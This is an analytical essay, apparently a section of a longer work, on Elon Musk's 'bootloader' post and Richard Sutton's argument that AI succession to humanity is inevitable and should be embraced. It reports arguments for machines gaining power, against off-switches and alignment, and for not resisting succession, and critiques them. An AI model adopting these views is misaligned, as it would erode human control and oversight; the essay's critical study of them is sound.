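| Reading | What Musk would be approving of | What happens to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Consolation | The best result open to a species that turns out to be a bootloader | Left open |
| Coexistence | Machines spreading through space while people live on | They survive |
| Merger | Altered or uploaded people spreading through space | Depends on what counts as human |
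| Replacement | Machines taking over from people | They die out or stop mattering |

On the consolation reading, Musk still thinks being a bootloader is a pity, but if we are one, it would be better to start something that fills the galaxy than something that dies out. Davis's comparison with immigrants at Ellis Island, who gave up a lot to give their children a start, fits this reading. The comparison also fits coexistence, because those parents didn't have to die for their children to do well. Musk wrote "a" success condition, which leaves room for others, and machines could colonise other stars without disturbing people on Earth. Rees forecasts roughly this.

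The merger reading relies on Musk's earlier opinions. Axios' *Elon Musk* reports a television interview in which he argued that people will have to merge with machines to survive the threat from AI. Someone who expects such a merger could think of the superintelligence among the stars as partly us. But this is a strained reading of the sentence, because a bootloader never becomes part of the operating system it starts.

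The replacement reading accepts the whole metaphor and takes "great" at face value. It explains the change of tone since 2014 better than the other readings do, and it explains why people appear in the sentence only as what starts the machines. Its weakness is that Musk didn't mention extinction or any duty to make way.

Fortune (2024) quotes Musk describing his religion as one of curiosity, in which "we want to expand the scope and scale of consciousness". Some readers infer from such values that he favors replacing humans. If consciousness is all that counts, conscious machines would do as well as people, and there could be far more of them. But a person can want more consciousness in the universe and also want human consciousness to be part of it.

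### How people took it

*Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects several of the reactions. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller wrote that Musk's endgame was finally clear. In response, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, called Musk's post terrifying and wrote that the world's richest man "is ready to replace humans with machines". Dean Ball of OpenAI summarised Musk as claiming that we are building a successor species, and asked others in the discussion whether they thought Musk was right. Musk was suing OpenAI, though that doesn't make Ball's summary wrong.

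Novak (2026), in *Elon Musk Has More Empathy for Robots Than Humans*, took Musk to be arguing "that it's not important to save humanity". He connected this with a remark from the same week, in which Musk approved of Anthropic's ban on users being repeatedly cruel to its models, writing that "Cruelty to something that believes it is experiencing pain is not ok." That remark implies that AI systems have, or at least could have, some moral standing. It doesn't imply that they should replace humans, just as opposing cruelty to pigs doesn't imply that pigs should.

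IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) was milder. It treated the post as a new version of the old warning, and Musk as still concerned about AI safety.

Few of these reactions mention that Musk was discussing what to call artificial intelligence. President Trump had signed an order in late September renaming it "Super Intelligence". *Elon Musk Fully Surrenders to Trump on 'Super Intelligence'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that early on 4 October Musk announced that he preferred the new term and agreed to change a company's name to match. Another user then pointed out that "Elon was calling it SI in 2014", presumably with the bootloader post in mind, and Musk's "success condition" remark was his reply.

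Musk has since said more, on a podcast hosted by his biographer Walter Isaacson on 20 October. Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) gives selected passages in Chinese. Musk said that AI still threatens human survival, that no single person can stop the race to build it, and that he would rather take part than watch. He doubted that people could keep control of machines far smarter than themselves, and expected such machines to treat us much as we treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve. He hoped that an AI built to be curious and to seek the truth would find human civilisation worth keeping.

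On 1 December an interviewer on "God Coded", a podcast from the magazine Tablet, asked Musk whether it would be a tragedy or a law of nature if humans were only a bootloader. Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), another Chinese translation of excerpts, gives his reply. He expects digital intelligence to exceed biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more, but he does not think humans should therefore step aside. He argues that nobody yet knows how robust digital intelligence is, whereas people cope well with conditions on Earth, so they should remain as a last safety backstop. His preferred future is the one in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, where superintelligent machines look after people and help them flourish. He also retold the story of his quarrel with Larry Page, in which he says he insisted that humans must still exist, and advised people who want humanity extinct to start with themselves.

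The backstop remark fits the metaphor surprisingly well, since a machine that might crash needs its bootloader to restart. But Musk gave this answer eight weeks after the post, so it is good evidence of what he was willing to defend in December but weaker evidence of what he had in mind in October.

### Ambiguity, equivocation and the motte-and-bailey

A word is ambiguous if it has separate meanings, as "bank" does, and vague if it has one meaning without a sharp boundary, as "tall" does. Musk's "propagating" is vague, because it could cover one probe at the nearest star or a billion inhabited systems. His "success" is ambiguous, because it can mean that a thing has done its job or that things have gone well for it. The first can be true without the second, as when a match burns up.

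*Equivocation* is an argument that only seems to work because a word changes its meaning on the way through. Musk's post contains no argument, but it is easy to build one out of it:

1. Humanity is a bootloader.
2. A bootloader succeeds when the main program takes over.
3. So humanity succeeds when superintelligence takes over.
4. We should welcome humanity's success.
5. So we should welcome superintelligence taking over.

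In steps 2 and 3, "success" means doing a job. Step 4 is plausible only if "success" means that things go well for people. An enthusiast and an alarmed critic could both supply this argument on Musk's behalf without noticing the change in meaning.

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel described a related manoeuvre in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005). A motte-and-bailey castle had a stone tower on a mound, the motte, beside an area of pleasant land, the bailey. People preferred to live in the bailey but could not defend it well, so they retreated to the tower when attackers came and returned once they had gone. In an argument, the bailey is a bold claim that someone wants to make, and the motte is a modest claim that is easy to defend. Shackel was criticising postmodernist writers. For example, someone claims that societies create reality, says when challenged only that societies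 shape what people believe about reality, and returns to the first claim once the challenger has left.

For succession, the bailey would be the claim that AI should replace humans, and the motte would be the claim that most intelligence will some day be artificial, which needs little defense.

In a 2014 post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, Shackel objected to the common practice of calling the motte-and-bailey a fallacy. Strictly, he wrote, the term describes a doctrine, a body of claims with a desirable part and a defensible part, and we should distinguish the doctrine from the tricks people play with it. The distinction matters when one person makes the bold claim and another defends the modest one. Neither has committed a fallacy, because neither has argued inconsistently. But if both profess the same doctrine, a critic can fairly complain that its modest part protects its bold part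 from criticism. The critic must show that they share a doctrine, and working in the same industry isn't enough to show that.

*Strategic ambiguity* is a broader idea than the motte-and-bailey. It is wording that benefits the speaker because it can be read in two ways, and the speaker doesn't retreat unless someone objects.

### When a hint pays better than plain speech

When a speaker is unclear, some listeners usually miss the point. Pinker, Nowak and Lee (2008), in *The logic of indirect speech*, ask why people hint anyway, and begin with a driver stopped by a policeman for speeding. The driver would like to offer a bribe but can't tell whether the officer is corrupt. He can say nothing, offer money openly, or hint, perhaps by asking whether they could settle the matter on the spot.

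*The Logic of Indirect Speech (Part One)* (2013), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, gives a numerical example of this. The ticket costs $100, the bribe $50 and an arrest for bribery $1,000, and half of all officers are corrupt. A corrupt officer understands the hint and takes the money, while an honest one may suspect something but can't prove it, and so writes the ticket.

| The driver | Cost if the officer is corrupt | Cost if the officer is honest | Expected cost |
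|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Offers money openly | $50 | $1,000 | $525 |
| Hints | $50 | $100 | $75 |

The driver does best by hinting at a bribe, because a hint can persuade a corrupt officer without leading an honest one to penalize the driver.

Real hints are less reliable. Suppose a corrupt officer catches the hint with probability *c*, and an honest officer makes an arrest over it with probability *h*. On the same figures, the expected cost of hinting is

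100 − 25*c* + 450*h*,

which is below the $100 for silence only if *c* is more than 18 times *h*. Even if every corrupt officer catches the hint, the driver should keep quiet once the risk of arrest from an honest one reaches about 5.6%. If only half of them catch it, the limit is 2.8%. A hint therefore has to be clear enough for friends and unclear enough for enemies, and where the penalty is heavy the gap has to be wide. If both kinds of officer respond to the same degree of directness, hinting is pointless.

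Speaking plainly works better than hinting when nearly all listeners are friendly. If 99% of officers are corrupt, openly offering a bribe costs $59.50 on average. A hint that no honest officer acts on, but that a fifth of the corrupt ones miss, costs $60.40 on average.

The same reasoning applies to a person who wants AI to replace humanity and is deciding whether to say so. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of the audience would be pleased and 90% appalled. Each pleased listener who understands the message gains the speaker 20 points, in recruits or investment, and each appalled listener who understands it loses the speaker 5. Silence scores 0. A plain statement scores 2 − 4.5, or −2.5 points per listener. A hint that four-fifths of the sympathisers understand gains 1.6, so it scores better than silence as long as fewer than about 36% of the others understand it.

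An academic like Shiller has different incentives. Philosophy journals reward a shocking thesis if the author states it clearly, and philosophers rarely risk losing customers by publishing one.

A driver's hint reaches one officer, who is either corrupt or honest, but a post to millions reaches friendly and hostile readers at once, and the hostile ones can watch the friendly ones celebrate. The blog post also points out that the driver's problem is not yet a proper game, because it ignores what the officer stands to gain or lose. Honest officers learn what drivers mean by offering to donate to the police benevolent fund once they have heard the offer enough times, and hostile readers may be learning what "bootloader" means in the same way.

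Pinker, Nowak and Lee think people hint even when they don't risk arrest, because a request that misjudges a relationship is embarrassing. In *Rationales for indirect speech*, Lee and Pinker (2010) develop this into a theory of the "strategic speaker", who wants deniability whenever a listener might be hostile. People hint even when everybody understands, because a plain statement creates *common knowledge*, meaning that each side knows, knows that the other knows, and so on. After a hint, both can carry on as if nothing had happened. Similarly, a regulator who strongly suspects that an executive would be happy to see humans replaced can still hold a normal meeting with them, which would be harder after a public declaration.

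*Communication and deniability*, a study of how audiences react to denials, begins by observing that a speaker can in theory always deny an implied meaning, because there is always some gap between words and what a person means by them, but that some denials are much more believable than others. *Does It Matter What Is Said and Who Said It?*, a paper on how American voters interpret politicians, gives an example of this gap. "Mary ate some of the cookies" suggests that she left a few, yet the speaker can add without contradiction that she ate them all. Musk could likewise have added "and I hope people are there to see it" without contradicting his sentence.

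None of this helps identify strategic speakers. The model shows what a driver who wants to bribe should do. We can't use it to infer from a driver's words that he wants to bribe, because an innocent driver who asks "Can we sort this out here?" might only want to pay the fine by card.

### Whether audiences punish ambiguity

Ambiguity would do speakers more harm than good if people distrusted vagueness. Michael Tomz and Robert Van Houweling tested this for politicians in *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity* (2009), using experiments in a national survey of Americans. Participants chose between hypothetical candidates whose positions were shown on a policy scale. Some candidates took an exact position, while others gave only a range. The candidates belonged to parties in some versions but not in others. The survey also measured participants' attitudes toward risk and how sure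 they were of their own views.

Vagueness did not put voters off overall, and it sometimes attracted them. When candidates had no party labels, it appealed to people who didn't mind risk or were unsure what they wanted. It helped candidates more when they had party labels. Voters assumed that a vague candidate from their own party was close to their position, and they didn't assume the worst about a vague candidate from the other party.

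Suppose, for example, that a voter stands at 3 on a seven-point scale. If her party's candidate says "4", she is one point away from him. If he says "somewhere from 2 to 6", she may decide that he probably means 3, and her neighbour at 5 may decide that he probably means 5. The range helps him if both conclude that he agrees with them.

Similarly, a Musk admirer who wants people to live on Mars and one who wants machines to inherit the galaxy could both enjoy the October post.

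The experiment is only a rough guide to Musk's case, however. Tomz and Van Houweling's vague candidates could have meant any point within a range, and neighboring points differed only a little. Musk's post has some possible readings in which people flourish and one in which they are gone. The participants also had to choose a candidate, but nobody has to choose Musk. Most importantly, they were judging an ordinary election issue of the tax-and-spending kind, and people may be less relaxed about vagueness when one of the possible meanings is the end of their species. Marcus and Miller evidently were less relaxed, but both are outspoken on the subject and may not be typical of the several million other people who saw the post.

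The results are also about voters, so they don't show why candidates are vague. Tomz and Van Houweling found in other data that real candidates are often ambiguous. This is consistent with ambiguity winning votes, but a candidate may be vague for other reasons and get the votes anyway.

### Other reasons for being unclear

People who don't know what they think tend to write unclearly about it. Fong, in *Musk highlights existential threat amid headlong race for AI*, reports that Musk sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI and robots annihilate humanity. Someone who believes that, builds both, and can't see how to stop the race has good reason to waver between dread and optimism, and wavering would produce an ambiguous record like Musk's.

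Or he may have changed his mind. His posts go from "hope we're not" in 2014 to a neutral forecast in 2025 and "great success" in 2026, and a change of mind over twelve years could explain that without any strategy. But two months after the last post, he told an interviewer that humans should stay, so either he changed his mind back quickly or his views never shifted as steadily as the posts suggest. He was certainly worried in 2014. Oxford Martin School's *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'* quotes another post from that August, in which he called AI "Potentially more dangerous than nukes".

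The October post may also have been partly a joke. Musk was bantering about a presidential rebranding exercise, and in that setting "great success condition" sounds like a wry reference to his own gloomy old line. This wouldn't rule out the replacement reading, because people joke about things they believe. People also often retreat from a claim by saying it was only a joke, so that defence is weak unless the joke was visible at the time.

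The post is only fifteen words long, which explains much of its ambiguity. Saying that humans would survive would have taken a few more. Brevity is a weaker excuse for not clarifying the post later, since X lets paying users write at length and Musk could have posted again when people became alarmed. But he posts so much that his silence about any one reply means little.

There may also be a commercial reason. SpaceX launches rockets and has an AI division, so a sentence about sending superintelligence to the stars is close to an advertisement for the company. An advertiser wants to sound grand and may not have considered what the sentence implies about humanity.

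Finally, some of the inconsistency comes from combining the views of different people. Novak moves from Musk's post to "many of his fellow tech bros", and then to the investor Peter Thiel, who hesitated when the columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether he would like humanity to survive. That hesitation is evidence about Thiel's views, not Musk's. Torres treats most of Silicon Valley as sharing one worldview, which Torres calls TESCREAL, an acronym for a group of ideologies that includes transhumanism and longtermism. If one member of such a group predicts machine dominance, another welcomes it and a third promises that people will be fine, an observer who treats "Silicon Valley" as one speaker will find contradictions. On Shackel's account, that could still be a fair criticism of a shared doctrine. But Torres also says that many in the movement reject AI successionism and want to become the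 successors themselves, so critics would also need to show how much doctrine the members share.

### The critic's matching error

A motte-and-bailey speaker makes the strong claim and retreats to the mild one. Critics can make the opposite mistake and treat the mild claim as proof of the strong one. They reason that because people who want humans replaced say AI will surpass us, anyone who says so must want humans replaced. But a person can predict something without wanting it, as economists do when they forecast recessions.

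The headline of Wright (2026) is "In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan". According to the caption under the picture, many influential leaders "have predicted" that machines will replace humanity as we know it. But people can predict something without planning it, and these leaders may not want it to happen. The article opens with stronger evidence: in 1987, Hans Moravec looked forward to machines "in whom we can take pride when they refer to themselves as our descendants". By speaking of pride, Moravec was approving of the outcome as well as forecasting it.

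One added word can misrepresent a forecast as a judgement. Novak summarises Musk as saying that the machines will become more intelligent than humanity can, "and they will rightly one day rule the universe". Musk had predicted roughly the first part, but Novak added "rightly".

A forecast is still some evidence of the forecaster's values. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 people who work on AI would be comfortable with human extinction, in line with the estimate by Andrew Critch that Hendrycks relies on. If 90% of those 100 and 30% of the other 900 publicly predict that machines will dominate, then 360 people make the prediction and 90 of them hold the strong claim. Hearing someone make the prediction should therefore raise the probability a critic assigns to that person holding the strong claim from 10% to 25%. But a critic who calls every such forecaster a successionist would still be wrong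 three times out of four.

The phrase "great success" made Musk's October post more than a bare forecast, so Marcus and the others had more to go on. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people hold the strong claim, and that 20% of them might write such a sentence at some point, compared with 2% of the rest. Then 20 of the 38 people who write it hold the strong claim, or 53%. If 5% of the rest might write it, perhaps because they are joking or enjoy grand phrases, the figure drops to 31%. These percentages are made up, and nobody knows the real ones, but reasonable guesses seem to give a probability well below the certainty implied by saying that Musk's endgame is finally clear.

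Critics who make this mistake also help people who do want humans replaced, because those people can point to the unfair accusations against people who only made forecasts and claim to be victims too. And if critics call a forecaster pro-extinction for predicting a loss of human control, the forecaster may stop predicting it, which leaves the public with less warning.

Musk's defenders can make the opposite error by finding a mild paraphrase that fits his words and concluding that he meant nothing else. The December interview is better evidence than such a paraphrase because he addressed the question there.

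### What would show intent

A critic who calls the October post strategically ambiguous would need reason to think that Musk saw both readings and left them open because it suited him. The best evidence would be private, such as a draft with the clearer wording crossed out, or a message telling a colleague that fans would understand and reporters couldn't prove anything. Court cases sometimes reveal such documents, but no message of that kind about this post is public.

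*Speakers Use Indirect Language to Pursue Their Own Goals* describes a "loophole" theory of indirect speech, in which vague wording lets speakers take back a meaning when someone openly challenges it and so keep their reputation. A speaker who does this should sound bolder among friends than under questioning. On both podcasts, Musk said he expected machines to outgrow human control and wanted human civilisation to last. This consistency is only weak evidence against a double message, because neither host was a successionist and listeners to a programme about God probably like to hear that people matter. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says 'Good Chance' Humans Are Made in God's Image* (2026) shows how well he suited that audience. An unguarded talk to people who hope for machine successors would be a stronger test.

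The wording someone uses after a clarification is even more telling. Someone who was misunderstood will usually avoid the phrase that caused the trouble or add the missing clause, while someone using a motte-and-bailey returns to the bold version once the criticism dies down. Musk's clarification, if it was one, is only a few days old. If he repeats the "great success" line without mentioning people, it will be harder to attribute the October post to carelessness.

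The AI work at Musk's companies is weak evidence of which claim he holds. He told Isaacson that he would rather take part in a race he can't stop, and someone who dreads the outcome could feel the same way.

Musk's statements so far only weakly support the claim that he wants humans gone. That claim depends mostly on one short post, and it conflicts with the fears he expressed in 2014, his own account of the quarrel with Page, and a direct answer he gave in December. The claim that he was being ambiguous on purpose has even less support, since the exchange was a casual one about a name, and carelessness would explain the ambiguity.

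His December answer, however, is more reassuring about human survival than about human control. In Banks's novels, people live long and pleasant lives, but machines called Minds make nearly all the important decisions. Anyone whose favourite future is the Culture accepts human disempowerment, provided that the machines in charge are kind. Musk compared the likely arrangement to chimpanzees in a reserve, and seems to regard it as one of the better possible outcomes.

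The backstop argument also gives a reason to keep people only while machines might fail. If engineers proved that digital intelligence could look after itself for a billion years, a bootloader would have no further use. If Musk still wanted people around, it must be because he would like them to exist and be happy, which is also what attracts him to the Culture. An interviewer could settle much of the dispute by asking him about that case.

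## Richard Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable

Musk didn't explain his reasons, but the computer scientist Richard Sutton has been giving his in talks and interviews for more than ten years. Sutton, a professor at the University of Alberta, is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. He won the 2024 Turing Award, computing's closest equivalent to the Nobel Prize. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that he considers large language models a "dead end" for superintelligence, because they rely on human knowledge and don't learn from experience once people are using them. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he describes Oak Lab, a company he co-founded to build agents that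 never stop learning, which are the kind of machine whose rise he predicts.

### The 2023 talk

On 7 July 2023, Sutton gave a keynote called "AI Succession" at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) quotes him as saying that people should not fear or resist succession, but should "embrace it and prepare for it". The paper treats this as a particularly bad case of "collaborationism" and criticizes Keen Technologies, an AI company, for offering him a partnership instead of shunning him. The term implies that AI is an occupying enemy, which is part of what Sutton disputes.

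The talk drew on Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988), which presents intelligent machines as the offspring of human minds. Moravec expected them to work for us for a while and then seek their own fortunes, as grown children do, while their aged parents faded away. He thought little would be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about us. The book gives Sutton both a forecast and a reason not to mind it, since a family that dies out is worse off than one whose children have left home.

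Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes Sutton as saying that AI "could displace us from existence". Sutton appears to have been quoting Moravec, so the words are weaker evidence of what Sutton expects. But he told the magazine that biological extinction is "not the point", because our understanding and intelligence can "go on without meat humans". In a 2015 talk, he asked his audience to suppose that everything fails and AI kills us all, and then asked whether it is "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life".

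At a University of Toronto conference about two weeks before the Shanghai talk, Sutton presented a much gentler view, in which AIs coexist with humans. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton wanted people to consider treating some AIs, though not self-driving cars, as citizens instead of tools, and that he imagined these AIs cooperating peacefully with humans who had different goals.

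### The four steps

Sutton gave his fullest argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025. In the transcript, Patel's *Richard Sutton*, it has four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, and there is no consensus about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
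4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession to AI, or to "AI-enabled, augmented humans", is inevitable. He called the four steps "clear and sure to happen". Patel agreed with all of them and moved on to what they imply, so he didn't test them in the interview.

The first step is true today, but the conclusion follows only if coordination is impossible. States without a common government have agreed to phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and nine have them now. AI is probably harder to control than either, because software is easy to copy and very profitable. Sutton can also say that a ban would have to last forever. If it had a 1% chance of failing each year, it would more likely than not fail within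 70 years. That is a good argument that a ban would not be permanent, but most people now alive would be dead by then, so they might reasonably still want one.

Oddly, Sutton gives the lack of coordination as a reason why succession is inevitable while also trying to talk people out of coordinating. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* covers a 2025 speech in which he objected to letters calling for a pause, to limits on AI's computing power and to aligning AI with people's goals. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) quotes him urging an audience in Singapore to "resist the calls for centralised control". His reason is respectable, since an authority strong enough to police all AI research might become a tyranny. But that makes coordination undesirable, which is a different premise from the lack of coordination that his argument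 relies on. That premise could also fail in a way he wouldn't like, if one government got superintelligence first and used it to become the unified authority that the world now lacks.

The second and third steps are the safest. Brains show that matter can be intelligent, and nothing suggests that evolution reached the maximum possible intelligence. Sutton's favourite example is Go. AlphaGo, which had studied human games, beat the best human players, and AlphaZero, which learned only by playing itself, surpassed AlphaGo. The second step may not be necessary, because companies have built very capable systems without understanding how they work. Calling succession inevitable does not specify when it will happen. According to BetaKit, Sutton had earlier put the chance of something like human-level AI at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040.

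### Whether intelligence brings power

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, and Sutton offers no evidence for it in the interview. The most intelligent humans seldom rule over other humans, even though humans rule over gorillas. Physicists often work for governments, and some engineers work for people who inherited their companies. People of ordinary intelligence gain power through property, law, weapons and other people's loyalty.

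Sutton likes the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. A reader replying to *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* points out that the goals needn't be the agent's own, so "An intelligent servant is quite conceivable". If so, a machine could be far better than any human at achieving goals and still spend its time doing what humans asked for.

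The best reply on Sutton's behalf is that people would hand over power gradually. If a machine invests better than its owner, the owner will let it manage the money. Resources are also useful for almost any goal, so a machine with its own goals would usually have a reason to gather them. *Why They Disagree* found seven arguments, from six speakers, that AI will become a successor species. The chain it reconstructs from them includes a step that Sutton leaves out, in which humans stop contributing anything necessary and become a bottleneck. Adding this step brings the argument close to the gradual scenario of Kulveit and colleagues. It also makes the argument much stronger, because otherwise humans could keep their position as owners and voters, or because the machines needed them.

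Sutton has also agreed with a remark that fits badly with the fourth step. At the Toronto conference, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argued that fear of AI comes from equating intelligence with dominance, and that there are "virtually zero instances" in history of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. The dodo and the great auk are counterexamples. Rifat reports that Sutton agreed with Agüera y Arcas and said he wanted to develop approaches that avoid dominance. *Richard Sutton 리처드 서튼 교수가 말하는 AI와의 공존*, by fishpoint, summarises another talk from that spring, in which Sutton traced the fear of AI to a human history of strong tribes enslaving or slaughtering weak ones. Sutton can consistently hold that machines will gain most of the power and won't use it to kill anyone, but he needs a reason to expect that restraint, and the four steps don't include one.

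### Succession to whom

"AI or augmented humans" covers two different futures. *Homo sapiens* might keep control through some of its members or their descendants if the successors are people with improved brains, but it might not if they are machines. Sutton has long kept both possibilities open. Amii's *Richard Sutton's AI Week Keynote* (2022) describes the field's aim as understanding intelligence well enough to "create (or become) beings of greater intelligence".

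Counting augmented humans as successors makes Sutton's conclusion easier to defend, because more futures then qualify as succession. If a lawyer with a good AI assistant is an augmented human, succession has already begun and few people need to worry about it. If only people with rebuilt brains count, Sutton needs to show that they could keep up with machines. His fourth step suggests that they couldn't. If pure AI turned out to be more intelligent than any human-machine combination, the AI would gain power and augmented humans would be a temporary stage. Something like this has happened in chess, where for some years a person with a computer could beat a computer alone, but now the person adds almost nothing.

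Sutton himself raises another difficulty when discussing AIs that send out copies to learn things and then absorb what the copies have learned. He warns in the interview that knowledge from outside could contain viruses or hidden goals, and that a mind could lose itself by absorbing it. He is talking about digital minds, but a person who connected their brain to one would face the same danger. Someone who augments themselves to be among the successors might instead be replaced by the augmentation.

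### From forecast to advice

Sutton says he is "just trying to be realistic" and asking "how we should feel about it". A moment later, he moves from forecast to advice by encouraging people to think positively about succession. He gave this advice more directly in Shanghai. He makes both the forecast and the advice openly and doesn't retreat from either, so this is not a motte-and-bailey. His advice contains several recommendations that need different support.

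Preparing is the easiest to justify. Suppose succession is certain, and that it will be worth 100 points if it goes well and 0 if it goes badly. A project that raises the chance of its going well from 50% to 60% adds 10 points of expected value. The gain is the same whether a future with only humans would have been worth 30 or 200, because that future isn't available. So two people who disagree completely about whether replacement is good should back the same project.

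They shouldn't feel the same way about it, though. The person who scores a human future at 30 can expect something better, on average. For the person who scores it at 200, even the best succession is a loss of 100. If inevitability were a reason to approve of succession, it would give both of them a reason to be pleased, but it gives the second person none. It does give them a reason to prepare, as a town should move its people uphill before a flood it can't stop.

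Not resisting is harder to justify than preparing, because it makes sense only if resistance is useless or does more harm than good. If resistance had even a 5% chance of preserving the human future, it would be worth 7.5 points to the person who scores that future at 200 (5% of the gap between 200 and the 50 that succession is worth on average), which is nearly as much as the project. Resistance can also change the terms of something it can't stop. In the Industrial Revolution, which Patel mentions as an example of change, the people who campaigned against child labour in factories didn't prevent industrialisation, but the world is better because they tried.

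Sutton argues against fear of AI partly by questioning the motives of those who spread it. In the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he tells a conference that certain organisations and people stoke this fear and benefit from it. That may be true of some of them, but founders of AI companies benefit when people are calm about AI.

To embrace succession, people must believe that it is good, or at least better than the alternatives. In the interview, Sutton argues for this by asking people to step back from being human and take "the point of view of the universe". In his account, dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets produced life, and life is now producing designed entities. Until now, he says, intelligent beings have been replicators, able to make more of themselves without understanding how intelligence works. Designed minds would understand it and could therefore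 change it, and he thinks we should be proud of starting this stage.

Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) quotes Sutton's description of superhuman AI as "beyond humanity, beyond life, beyond good and bad", and objects that many thinkers like him confuse evolution with progress and goodness. The objection seems right, because coming later doesn't make something better. And if AI really is beyond good and bad, it is hard to see why anyone should be proud of it. Sutton's list, in which designed minds follow stars, planets and life, also fits coexistence better than succession, because planets did not replace stars and life did not replace planets.

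Replicated and designed minds also differ less than Sutton suggests. According to The Tech, he hopes that the core of an intelligent agent might take about five pages of code and contain nothing specific to the world. Its builders would understand that code, but they wouldn't necessarily understand what the agent had come to believe or want after ten years of experience, just as parents don't necessarily understand what their children have come to believe or want.

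Sutton also makes a separate moral argument in Rifat's report, that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. This is a serious point if the machines can suffer or have interests of their own, and it doesn't depend on succession being inevitable. On its face it supports equality, since freeing slaves doesn't mean giving them control of the government. But AIs can be copied, so equality might lead to succession anyway. If humans and 822 billion artificial minds had one vote each, humans would have 1% of the votes. Making AIs citizens while keeping a lasting say for humans would require a constitution that protects the minority.

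If it is wrong for humans to keep capable machines at their mercy, it also seems wrong for machines to have that power over humans. *Why We Shouldn't Want to Be the Pets of Super-intelligent Machines* (Meckien, 2024) introduces a talk by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argues that superintelligence would be disastrous even if it were friendly. Sparrow draws on Philip Pettit's view that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere with them at will, however kindly the other behaves.

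Sutton's approval of succession depends more on the premise of cosmic progress than on the other two. If succession were avoidable but still the next great stage of the universe, he would presumably still want it. If it were inevitable but not progress, his argument would support resignation and some planning. If AIs deserved freedom but were not a step forward, he could ask for their rights without asking anyone to celebrate. The abstract of Sutton's February talk *The future of AI* (2026) combines the premises of inevitability and progress. It suggests seeing AI as the universe's "inevitable next big step" and concludes that people should embrace it. That conclusion depends mostly on the words "next big step", while "inevitable" makes it sound less like a matter of opinion.

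### AIs as children

In remarks to the Wall Street Journal that Slashdot reproduces, Sutton asked whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. He complained that most discussion of AI assumes we should want control. He told Patel that we can choose to see AIs as our offspring and take pride in them, or as strangers and be horrified.

The button makes the comparison look better than it is. Switching off a child kills it, while a program that someone has stopped and saved can start again later, which is more like sleep. Parents also aren't the only check on a child. Someone who grows up dangerous faces neighbours, employers and police who are about as strong and clever as they are, but those people would not be as strong or clever as a superintelligence.

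The main objection is that children come with a human nature that nobody had to design. Most of them grow up able to feel affection, shame and pity, even when their parents are mediocre, which is why parents can safely let them choose their own lives. An AI may have none of these feelings. One could reply that adopted children are fully their parents' children without sharing their genes, so kinship doesn't depend on biology. We could therefore love an AI as our own, but it might still not turn out like a child, because adopted children have a human nature and an AI may not.

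In reinforcement learning, Sutton's own field, somebody has to specify the reward. He told Patel that the right thing for a reinforcement learning agent to do is whatever gets it reward, and an engineer who leaves the reward blank gets an agent that learns to do nothing in particular. Yet Sutton asks who has the authority to decide what goals an AI should have, as if people could decline to decide, the way a parent can refrain from planning a daughter's career.

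Patel made a version of this point when he said that parents shouldn't plan for a son to become president, but they do try to give their children good values in case they end up with power, and they worry about some heirs more than others. He added that Nazis were human too, and nobody would want to hand the future to a generation of them. Sutton asked whether there are universal values everyone can agree on. Patel doubted it, but said people can still give their children a good education. Sutton accepted most of Patel's argument.

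In Singapore, Sutton said we should bring AIs up by changing the world they live in instead of changing the AIs, because people who grow up where it isn't rational to cooperate won't cooperate. This makes sense for agents that need each other. But if the fourth step is right, humans will eventually have little to offer AIs or threaten them with, and an AI that had learned to cooperate because it benefited would have no reason to continue. Someone would have had to give it another reason to care about people.

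### How the wording changed

| When | What Sutton said | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | If AI killed us all, would it be so bad that humans weren't the final form of intelligence? | Jacobin |
| 2022 | The goal is to create or become more intelligent beings | Amii |
| July 2023 | People should not fear or resist succession, but embrace it and prepare for it | *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* |
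| June 2025 | AI is the universe's inevitable next step, and the result will be an "unalloyed good" | NUS News |
| September 2025 | Succession to AI or augmented humans is inevitable, and could turn out well or badly | Patel |
| February 2026 | AI "can be viewed as" the inevitable next big step, and people should embrace it | Sutton |
| 2026 | Humans will not become irrelevant | Sequoia Capital |

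Sutton's forecast that AI will succeed humans, and his advice to welcome it, have hardly changed since 2023. His confidence that the outcome will be good has varied more. In June 2025 he described it as an unalloyed good, but three months later he allowed for bad outcomes. The February 2026 abstract doesn't use the word "succession", though it still includes the cosmic story and the call to embrace AI.

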